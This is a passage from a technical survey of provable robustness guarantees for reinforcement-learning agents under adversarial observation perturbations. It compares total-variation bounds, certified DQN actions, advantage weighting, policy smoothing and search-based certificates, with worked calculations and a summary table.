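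Much of the looseness comes from step 2. Training starts from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances and so have a spectral norm of 1, apart from any scaling. For an orthogonal matrix the size of the middle layer, 256 by 256, the Frobenius norm is 16 and the alternative is typically about 13, so a single layer can inflate the estimate more than tenfold.

Besides the uncorrected constant, two other errors affect whether the bound is valid. The first is that the proof measures the attack by its straight-line distance, but the attack in the experiments can shift every sensor reading by $\epsilon$ at once. Hopper has 11 readings, so the straight-line distance can be up to $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, times $\epsilon$, and the bound has to grow by the same factor. It would then be informative on Hopper only if $\tilde{L}$ were below about 0.01.

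The other error concerns policies that choose from a list of actions with a softmax over the network's outputs. The proof limits the total variation to a quarter of the distance the outputs move, but the correct factor is $\sqrt{2}/4$, about 0.35. If a policy has two actions, both with an output of 0, and an attack changes the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1, the total variation is 0.050, but the published limit is 0.035. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which use Gaussian policies.

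Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "can be loose in practice." They also give a local version, based on the network's slope at the current state and a limit on how fast the slope changes. The local bound is usually much tighter, but pruning can increase it. They call it exact for networks built from $\max(0,x)$, which is true only if the attack doesn't move any neuron's input across zero. For example, the slope at $x = -0.01$ is 0, but an attack that moves $x$ to 0.05 still changes the output.

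### Certifying every action

The bound gives a useful certificate when the divergence is exactly zero, which some deterministic policies achieve. For a DQN agent, convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the inner maximum in the SA-DQN penalty. If this limit is negative in state $s$, no allowed attack can change the agent's choice there. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with the relaxation-based penalty and reported the share of actions that passed this test during 50 episodes of four Atari games. The attack could change each pixel by one brightness level.

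| Game | Certified actions | Clean score | Score under a 50-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

The certified agent on Freeway scores 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN agent. Agents trained with gradient search instead of relaxation had no certified actions in any of the four games, but the ten-step attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on Pong didn't lower the Pong agent's score. The RoadRunner agent also scored no lower under attack, though fewer than half of its actions were certified. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that an agent is vulnerable.

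If every action in an episode passes the test, the attack can't change that episode's score. Suppose an attacked agent and an unattacked one start in the same state and meet the same random events. Both take the same first action, so they receive the same reward and reach the same next state. The action there also passes the test, so the same reasoning applies at every step until the episode ends. This argument needs no horizon factor or reward limits, and it applies to the undiscounted score. It involves only the states that the unattacked agent visits, because the attacked agent visits the same ones.

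The certificate can't extend past a single uncertified action, because the attack may change that action and take the agent to a state that the original episode never reached and nobody has tested. In a 1,000-step episode of BankHeist, about 16 steps are uncertified. If these are evenly spread, the first comes after about 60 steps, and the certificate covers only the reward earned before it. The average-state bound doesn't help, because an average divergence of 1.6% is above the threshold of 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

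One could instead play out every possible attack. With $n$ uncertified steps and $m$ possible actions at each, this takes $m^n$ runs. (The paper mistakenly writes $n^m$.) For 16 steps with two possible actions each, that is 65,536 runs, and these may reach new states that add further uncertified steps. RoadRunner has about 525 uncertified steps per 1,000, so with two possible actions at each, covering 1,000 steps would take about $10^{158}$ runs.

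Even the Pong result covers only the episodes that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the game starts from a random state and they consider it impractical to check every possible start. They compare this with image classification, where certified defences also guarantee results only for a particular set of test images.

### A statistical certificate

All 50 Pong test episodes were fully certified and ended with the maximum score of 21. If the episodes were independent and played no part in choosing the agent, then with 95% confidence at least 94.2% of new episodes would also be fully certified and end with a score of 21. In the rest, an attack could at worst reduce the score to −21. The average score under the strongest attack would therefore be at least 18.6, with 95% confidence.

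The average-state bound allows a similar certificate for random policies, including those for robots, because ordinary runs are enough to estimate the average divergence:

1. Fix the policy, including its action noise, and run it without an attack. Before each action, end the run with probability $1-\gamma$ and record the current state. In the survival reading of the discount factor, this state is a random draw from the discounted state distribution.
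2. Use convex relaxation to compute an upper limit $U$ on the total variation within $B(s)$ for the recorded state.
3. Repeat this for $n$ independent runs, average the limits, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Multiply the result by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and subtract it from a lower confidence limit on the policy's clean value.

The margin has to be small compared with 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each $U$ lies between 0 and 1, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.001 takes 1.5 million runs, or about 150 million steps at 100 steps per run. For comparison, SA-PPO trained on Hopper for 2 million steps. If the limits barely vary between states, an inequality that uses their measured variance gives about the same margin with 10,000 runs. Either number of runs is feasible in a simulator, but probably not on a physical robot.

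The same approach works for undiscounted scores. In an episode of $T$ steps, a first deviation at step $t$ can cost at most the reward range for each of the remaining $T-t$ steps, counting from zero. The loss is therefore at most

$$(R_{\text{hi}}-R_{\text{lo}})\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\,U(s_t)\Bigr],$$

and a developer can estimate the expectation by averaging the sum over complete episodes.

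The certificate depends on some conditions that the data can't establish. The reward limits must hold for every possible reward, not just those seen in the runs. The starting states must have the same distribution in use as in the test, and the action noise must stay on. A developer who picks the best of several policies needs to certify it with runs that weren't used to pick it.

With present agents, though, the size of the average limit is a bigger obstacle than sampling. For SA-PPO on Hopper, the average is up to 0.196, and more runs would only measure it more precisely, while even the discounted bound needs an average below 0.01.

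## Tighter bounds and other ways to guarantee a return

Any guarantee tighter than the coupling bound has to use more information than $\delta$, the discount factor and the reward limits. This can be how much return each wrong action loses, the returns from test runs of a noisy version of the policy, or a simulator for trying out the attacker's options. With a complete model and few enough states, the Bellman operator for the strongest attack gives the exact return lost to that attack, so no bound is needed.

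### Weighting each changed action by its cost

Written with the advantages of the unattacked policy, the performance difference lemma gives the value gap exactly:

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\,h(s),\qquad h(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

As before, $h(s)$ is the expected loss from a single false observation in state $s$. If $h(s)$ never exceeds $h_{\max}$ in any state under any allowed attack, the value gap is at most $h_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

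The bound $c\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is looser because it multiplies the largest loss from a wrong action by the largest change in the policy, even if the two occur in different states. Suppose an attack can completely change a Pong agent's action while the ball is far away, when a wrong action loses at most 0.01. When the ball is near the paddle, a wrong action loses 1, but the attack moves only 1% of the probability. In both situations $h$ is at most 0.01, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the gap is at most 1. Since $c$ and $\delta$ are both 1, the looser bound allows a gap of 100.

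Weighting by cost also works for deterministic policies. In the earlier task with squared-distance penalties, where the total variation bound gave no guarantee for a noiseless agent, the lemma gives the true gap of 0.25. The RADIAL-type bound of Andam and colleagues weights only part of the loss by advantages.

However, the bound needs the true advantages in every state the attacked agent may reach. For a robot, a developer can only estimate them, usually with a neural network. If the estimates are wrong by at most $e$, adding $e/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound makes it valid again, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of 0.1 adds 10 units of return. But $e$ is unknown, because the developer trains the network on states and actions that the unattacked agent encounters, and an attack may lead the agent to others. If the network estimates that a harmful action loses little return, the guarantee can be false,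 and the calculation won't reveal the error.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) raises a similar objection to an earlier certificate for DQN agents by Lütjens and colleagues. That certificate bounds how far an attack can change the network's estimated action-values, which may differ from the rewards the agent earns.

### Fitting the attack to a tolerated loss

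In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) fix a tolerated loss of discounted return and look for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss within it, rather than fixing the set and bounding the loss. The set has a separate limit for each sensor reading, and these limits vary by state.

Using the same error limit for every reading is crude because an agent can be much more sensitive to errors in some readings than in others. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues added a constant 0.4 to one reading at a time for an ordinary PPO agent, which scored 3,548 without any error. The agent scored 3,584 with the error in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's angular velocity.

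Ideally, the limits would keep the average of $h(s)$ over the attacked agent's states below $1-\gamma$ times the tolerated loss. Those states aren't known until the attack is chosen, so Chen and colleagues average over the unattacked agent's states instead. To allow for the difference, they add a penalty of $w$ times the KL divergence between the attacked and unattacked policies. They then approximate both terms by quadratic functions of the shift in the observation, which gives a formula for each limit. The limit on a reading is tight in states where changing it would greatly reduce the return or strongly change the policy.

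If the limits satisfied the penalized constraint exactly, the loss could still exceed the tolerance, but by no more than

$$\frac{\gamma^2\,\max|A_\pi|^2}{2w\,(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The cube of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, comes from replacing a square root with a linear penalty. The error from using the wrong states is at most proportional to $\sqrt{K}/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the average KL divergence. Bounding this error by a penalty $wK$ plus a constant requires a constant proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Converting the loss per step to a loss of return multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

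This limit is far too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest advantage of 1 and $w = 0.25$, the highest weight in the experiments, it allows an overshoot of about 2 million, while the Hopper agents' discounted returns were below 270. Reducing the overshoot to 10 would require a weight of about 49,000. The experiments also rely on the quadratic approximations and a learned advantage network, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them.

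In practice, the method did much better than its theory guarantees. Chen and colleagues tested four training methods on three robots with tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and recorded the largest loss under any of four attacks. The loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 cases, and within 125% of it in 41. The worst failure was an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d that lost 128 with a tolerance of 40. Without the KL penalty, every agent exceeded a tolerance of 20, losing between 55 and 285.

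A uniform limit predicts the loss much less accurately. On HalfCheetah, shifting every reading by up to 0.1 reduced the PPO agent's discounted return by 254 units and the SA-PPO agent's by 1.4. The tolerance is therefore useful for choosing an attack size, but it is not a guarantee.

Tolerating a small loss of discounted return can also mean accepting a large loss of total score. With a tolerance of 40, one of the attacks lowered the SA-PPO agent's discounted return on Hopper by about 30 units, or 12%. The agent's total score fell by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198.

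### Adding noise to the observations

Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the agent chooses an action. The certificate uses only the total rewards that this noisy agent earns in test episodes, so it requires neither advantages nor a limit on how much the policy changes.

The attacker has one budget for the whole episode instead of a limit at each step. If $\epsilon_t$ is the shift in the observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

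$$\sqrt{\|\epsilon_0\|^2+\|\epsilon_1\|^2+\|\epsilon_2\|^2+\dots}\;\le\; B,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is straight-line distance. With $B = 1$, an attacker can shift 100 observations by 0.1 each, or save everything for a single shift of 1 at the moment when the ball reaches the paddle. The attacker may also react to everything that has happened so far.

The guarantee follows in five steps:

1. Treat all the noise in an episode as one long random vector. Without an attack, it has a Gaussian distribution centred at zero.
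2. An attack that the attacker plans in advance moves the centre by at most $B$ and leaves the shape unchanged. Everything else in the episode responds to the noisy observations by the same rules as before.
3. Take any outcome that has probability $p$ without an attack, such as winning the game. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the attack does most harm if the outcome depends only on whether the noise lies on one side of a flat boundary. The probability under attack is therefore at least
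$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr).$$
4. Extend this to attackers who react. Their later shifts depend on earlier noise, so the shifted distribution is no longer Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues work backwards from the end of the episode and show that merging the last two shifts into one leaves the worst case unchanged. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the formula in step 3 applies.
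5. Apply the formula to the probability of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on. For a score that counts whole points from zero, the sum of these probabilities is the average score, so the sum of their lower limits is a guaranteed average.

If the noisy agent wins 95% of its games, it wins at least 87% under an attack with $B = 0.5\sigma$, at least 74% with $B = \sigma$, and at least 36% with $B = 2\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the formula gives the exact probability, so no certificate that uses only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ can guarantee more.

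The method is closely related to the total-variation bound. The largest drop in probability that the formula allows for any $p$ is the total variation between two Gaussians whose centres are $B$ apart. But smoothing measures the change once, over the whole episode, instead of adding up the changes at each step.

The guaranteed return depends heavily on the method used to bound it, even for the same policy and attack. Suppose the noisy agent wins 95% of games that last 100 steps, and the attacker may shift each observation by a tenth of $\sigma$. The total variation between the agent's action distributions with and without the attack is at most 0.04 at each step. Under the coupling argument, the attacked and unattacked agents could choose different actions at some step with probability up to 0.98, so this argument cannot guarantee any wins. Adding up KL divergences and applying Pinsker's inequality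 once guarantees a win rate of 45%, and the smoothing formula guarantees 74%.

### What smoothing costs

The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so it no longer applies if the developer turns the noise off after testing. The agent therefore has to play well with noisy observations, which is why Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training.

The number of test runs also limits what the method can certify. Each certificate uses 10,000 episodes and holds with 95% confidence. Even if an agent wins all 10,000, we can conclude only that its win rate is above 99.97%, which guarantees a win rate of 67% at $B = 3\sigma$. An episode of one-round Pong, which ends after the first goal, takes about 0.4 seconds on one graphics processor, so a certificate takes a little over an hour.

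Kumar and colleagues certified agents on CartPole, Mountain Car, one-round Pong and 250 steps of Freeway. On CartPole and one-round Pong, the guaranteed scores were higher than what undefended agents scored under an actual attack. The smoothed agents scored far higher under attack than their certificates guaranteed, although this may only mean that the attack was weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 goals. The formula accounts for games in which a single well-placed shift decides every later round, but in Pong each round depends only slightly on the one before. To lower the average result over many rounds, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent cannot tolerate a matching increase in noise.

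Limiting the attack at each step causes the same difficulty. Shifting each of $H$ observations by up to $\epsilon$ uses a total budget of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$, so the noise must also grow with $\sqrt{H}$ to keep the same guarantee. The attack on Hopper moves each of 11 readings by 0.075 standard deviations for up to 1,000 steps, which requires a budget of up to 7.9. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 for that budget would require noise with a standard deviation almost eight times that of the sensor readings.

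Changing all 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame by one brightness level is a shift of 0.33 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. Doing this for 100 frames takes a budget of 3.3. Smoothing is therefore a poor match for the tiny but constant attack against which Zhang and colleagues could certify every action in Pong, but it suits an attacker who can make a few larger changes.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives two smoothing certificates for attacks limited in size at each step. One bounds the average return, allowing a loss of up to $0.80\,\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ times the range of possible returns. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because a factor of 0.40 suffices for Gaussian noise. The other bounds a percentile of the return. For example, if $\epsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack.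 The percentile certificate was much tighter in the paper's experiments. The proofs treat the shifts as a sequence fixed in advance, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends the percentile result to attackers who react.

### Other divergences and aversion to risk

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mu and colleagues, certifies the average return without going through thresholds. The attack can change the distribution of episodes only by a limited divergence, so the method minimizes the average return over all distributions within that limit. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global, and its solution can be estimated from sampled returns. Different divergences allow the attacker's budget to be measured in other ways, such as the sum of the absolute shifts or the number of changed coordinates.

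Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this approach in September 2026 to users who dislike uncertain returns. They replace the average return with the exponential utility

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\theta\,\cdot\,\text{return}}\bigr],\qquad \theta<0.$$

A more negative $\theta$ gives more weight to the worst outcomes. With $\theta = -0.2$, a policy that always returns 10 has a utility of 10, while a policy that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability has a utility of about 3.4.

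Their proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that an early change affects everything that follows, but this does not prove that later changes add nothing. For the two kinds of budget in their experiments, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies the assumption, because it reduces any attack over the episode to one on the first observation.

The experiments cover Lunar Lander with a noise level of 0.05, CartPole with 0.2 and a machine-maintenance problem with 0.5, all with 99% confidence. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than ordinary ones, even when the guarantee was for the average return. On Lunar Lander, the guarantees rose as the training value of $\theta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

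The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine has failed, and the best policy repairs when wear passes a threshold. A cautious policy repairs at a lower threshold, so a false reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to prevent a repair, but too low a threshold leads to needless repairs.

Li, Panda and Xiang report the clearest benefit for large budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. On Lunar Lander they tested budgets of up to 1, which is 20 times the noise level. At a budget of 0.3, an outcome that occurs in 99.97% of unattacked episodes has a guaranteed probability of only 0.5% under attack. So over most of the tested range, a valid certificate of this kind can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return.

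### Searching the attacker's options

The action certificates of Zhang and colleagues stop at the first action that an attack might change. The search method in *CROP* continues past that point by following each action the attack could cause. It applies to DQN agents in deterministic environments, where the attack can shift each observation by at most $\epsilon$.

The agent first averages its estimated action-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The averaging limits how fast these values can change. Let $q_1$ be the average value of the best action and $q_{k+1}$ that of the action ranked $k+1$, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attack can force an action ranked below $k$ only if the shift is at least

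$$r_k=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_{k+1})\Bigr].$$

The factor of one half is there because the same shift can lower the best action's value and raise another action's. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and rescaled values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, an attack needs a shift of at least 0.038 to force the second action and 0.090 to force the third, so an attacker limited to 0.05 might force the second but cannot force the third.

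The search then builds a tree of possible episodes:

1. Play the episode without an attack. In each state, record the shift needed to force each alternative action, and put these numbers in a queue.
2. Raise $\epsilon$ to the smallest number in the queue. Return the simulator to that state, take the alternative action and play on.
3. In every new state, follow all the actions that an attack of size $\epsilon$ might force, and add the shifts for the others to the queue.
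4. Once every branch is complete, take the lowest return in the tree. The agent earns at least this much under any attack too small to open the next branch.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or $\epsilon$ reaches a chosen maximum.

This guarantee has no horizon factor, because the simulator supplies the actual consequences of each action instead of the worst that the reward limits allow. It can be loose only because the formula may fail to rule out actions that no allowed observation would trigger. However, the certificate covers only one starting state and applies to the agent that averages its action-values, not to the original DQN.

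The search is difficult because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of vulnerable steps, as in the RoadRunner calculation. A larger $\epsilon$ makes more steps vulnerable and allows more actions at each. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by cutting off branches that can't change the result and by storing states they have already explored. Storing states helps most when different sequences lead back to the same few states. In the three-state ring, for example, there are at most three different states to explore at each time step, however long the episode is.

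The experiments compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway-driving simulation. On Freeway, the guaranteed return often equalled the agent's return under an actual attack, so the guarantee could not have been higher. RADIAL had the highest guarantees there, followed by the two versions of SA-DQN. On Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small attacks and low noise, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation did best.

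### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists the routes in rough order of how much they need to know about the environment.

| Route | Information needed | Attack budget | Effect of the horizon | Largest task shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation bound | Proven limit on the policy's divergence, reward limits | Per step | Loss grows with its square, up to the ceiling | Humanoid, but vacuous |
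| Advantage weighting (Chen and colleagues) | True advantages wherever an attack may lead | Per step, different for each reading | Linear if the advantages are exact; cubic limit on overshoot | Walker2d and HalfCheetah, without a guarantee |
| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Returns from about 10,000 noisy episodes | Whole episode | None for a fixed budget | Freeway, 250 steps |
| Risk-sensitive smoothing (Li, Panda and Xiang) | Returns from noisy episodes | Whole episode | None for a fixed budget | Lunar Lander |
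| Smoothing in *CROP* (Wu and colleagues) | Returns from noisy episodes | Per step | Required noise grows with its square root | Freeway and Pong |
| Search in *CROP* (Wu and colleagues) | Deterministic simulator that can return to any state, short list of actions | Per step | None in the guarantee, but computing time can grow exponentially | Freeway; Pong for small attacks |

None of these methods has produced a useful guarantee for a simulated walking robot. The search can't handle continuous actions. Smoothing can, and has done so on Mountain Car, but when the attack is limited at each step, smoothing needs too much noise over 1,000 steps.

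The total-variation bound remains the better choice for training. A developer can compute the divergence and its gradient from the network and the recorded states alone, so every small update can reduce the divergence. A smoothing certificate requires thousands of new episodes after each change to the policy. The result of a search can stay constant until one action changes and then jump, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

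The bound is also the only option in the table when a developer has neither a simulator nor enough test runs. A limit on the divergence in all states, such as one from a Lipschitz constant, requires only the network's weights and the size of the action noise. The bound stays valid if the robot's mass or the ground under it changes, because the theorem's constant doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Certificates from test episodes or a simulator apply only to the environment where the developer obtained them.

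This general bound is still useful when the horizon is short. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the attack can reduce the return by at most 1% of the trivial ceiling, and calculating this limit requires no further information about the task. For longer tasks, a developer can train with the SA regularizer and certify the policy with a different method. The results on Freeway and Pong support this combination, since the SA-DQN agents were among those with the highest guaranteed returns.
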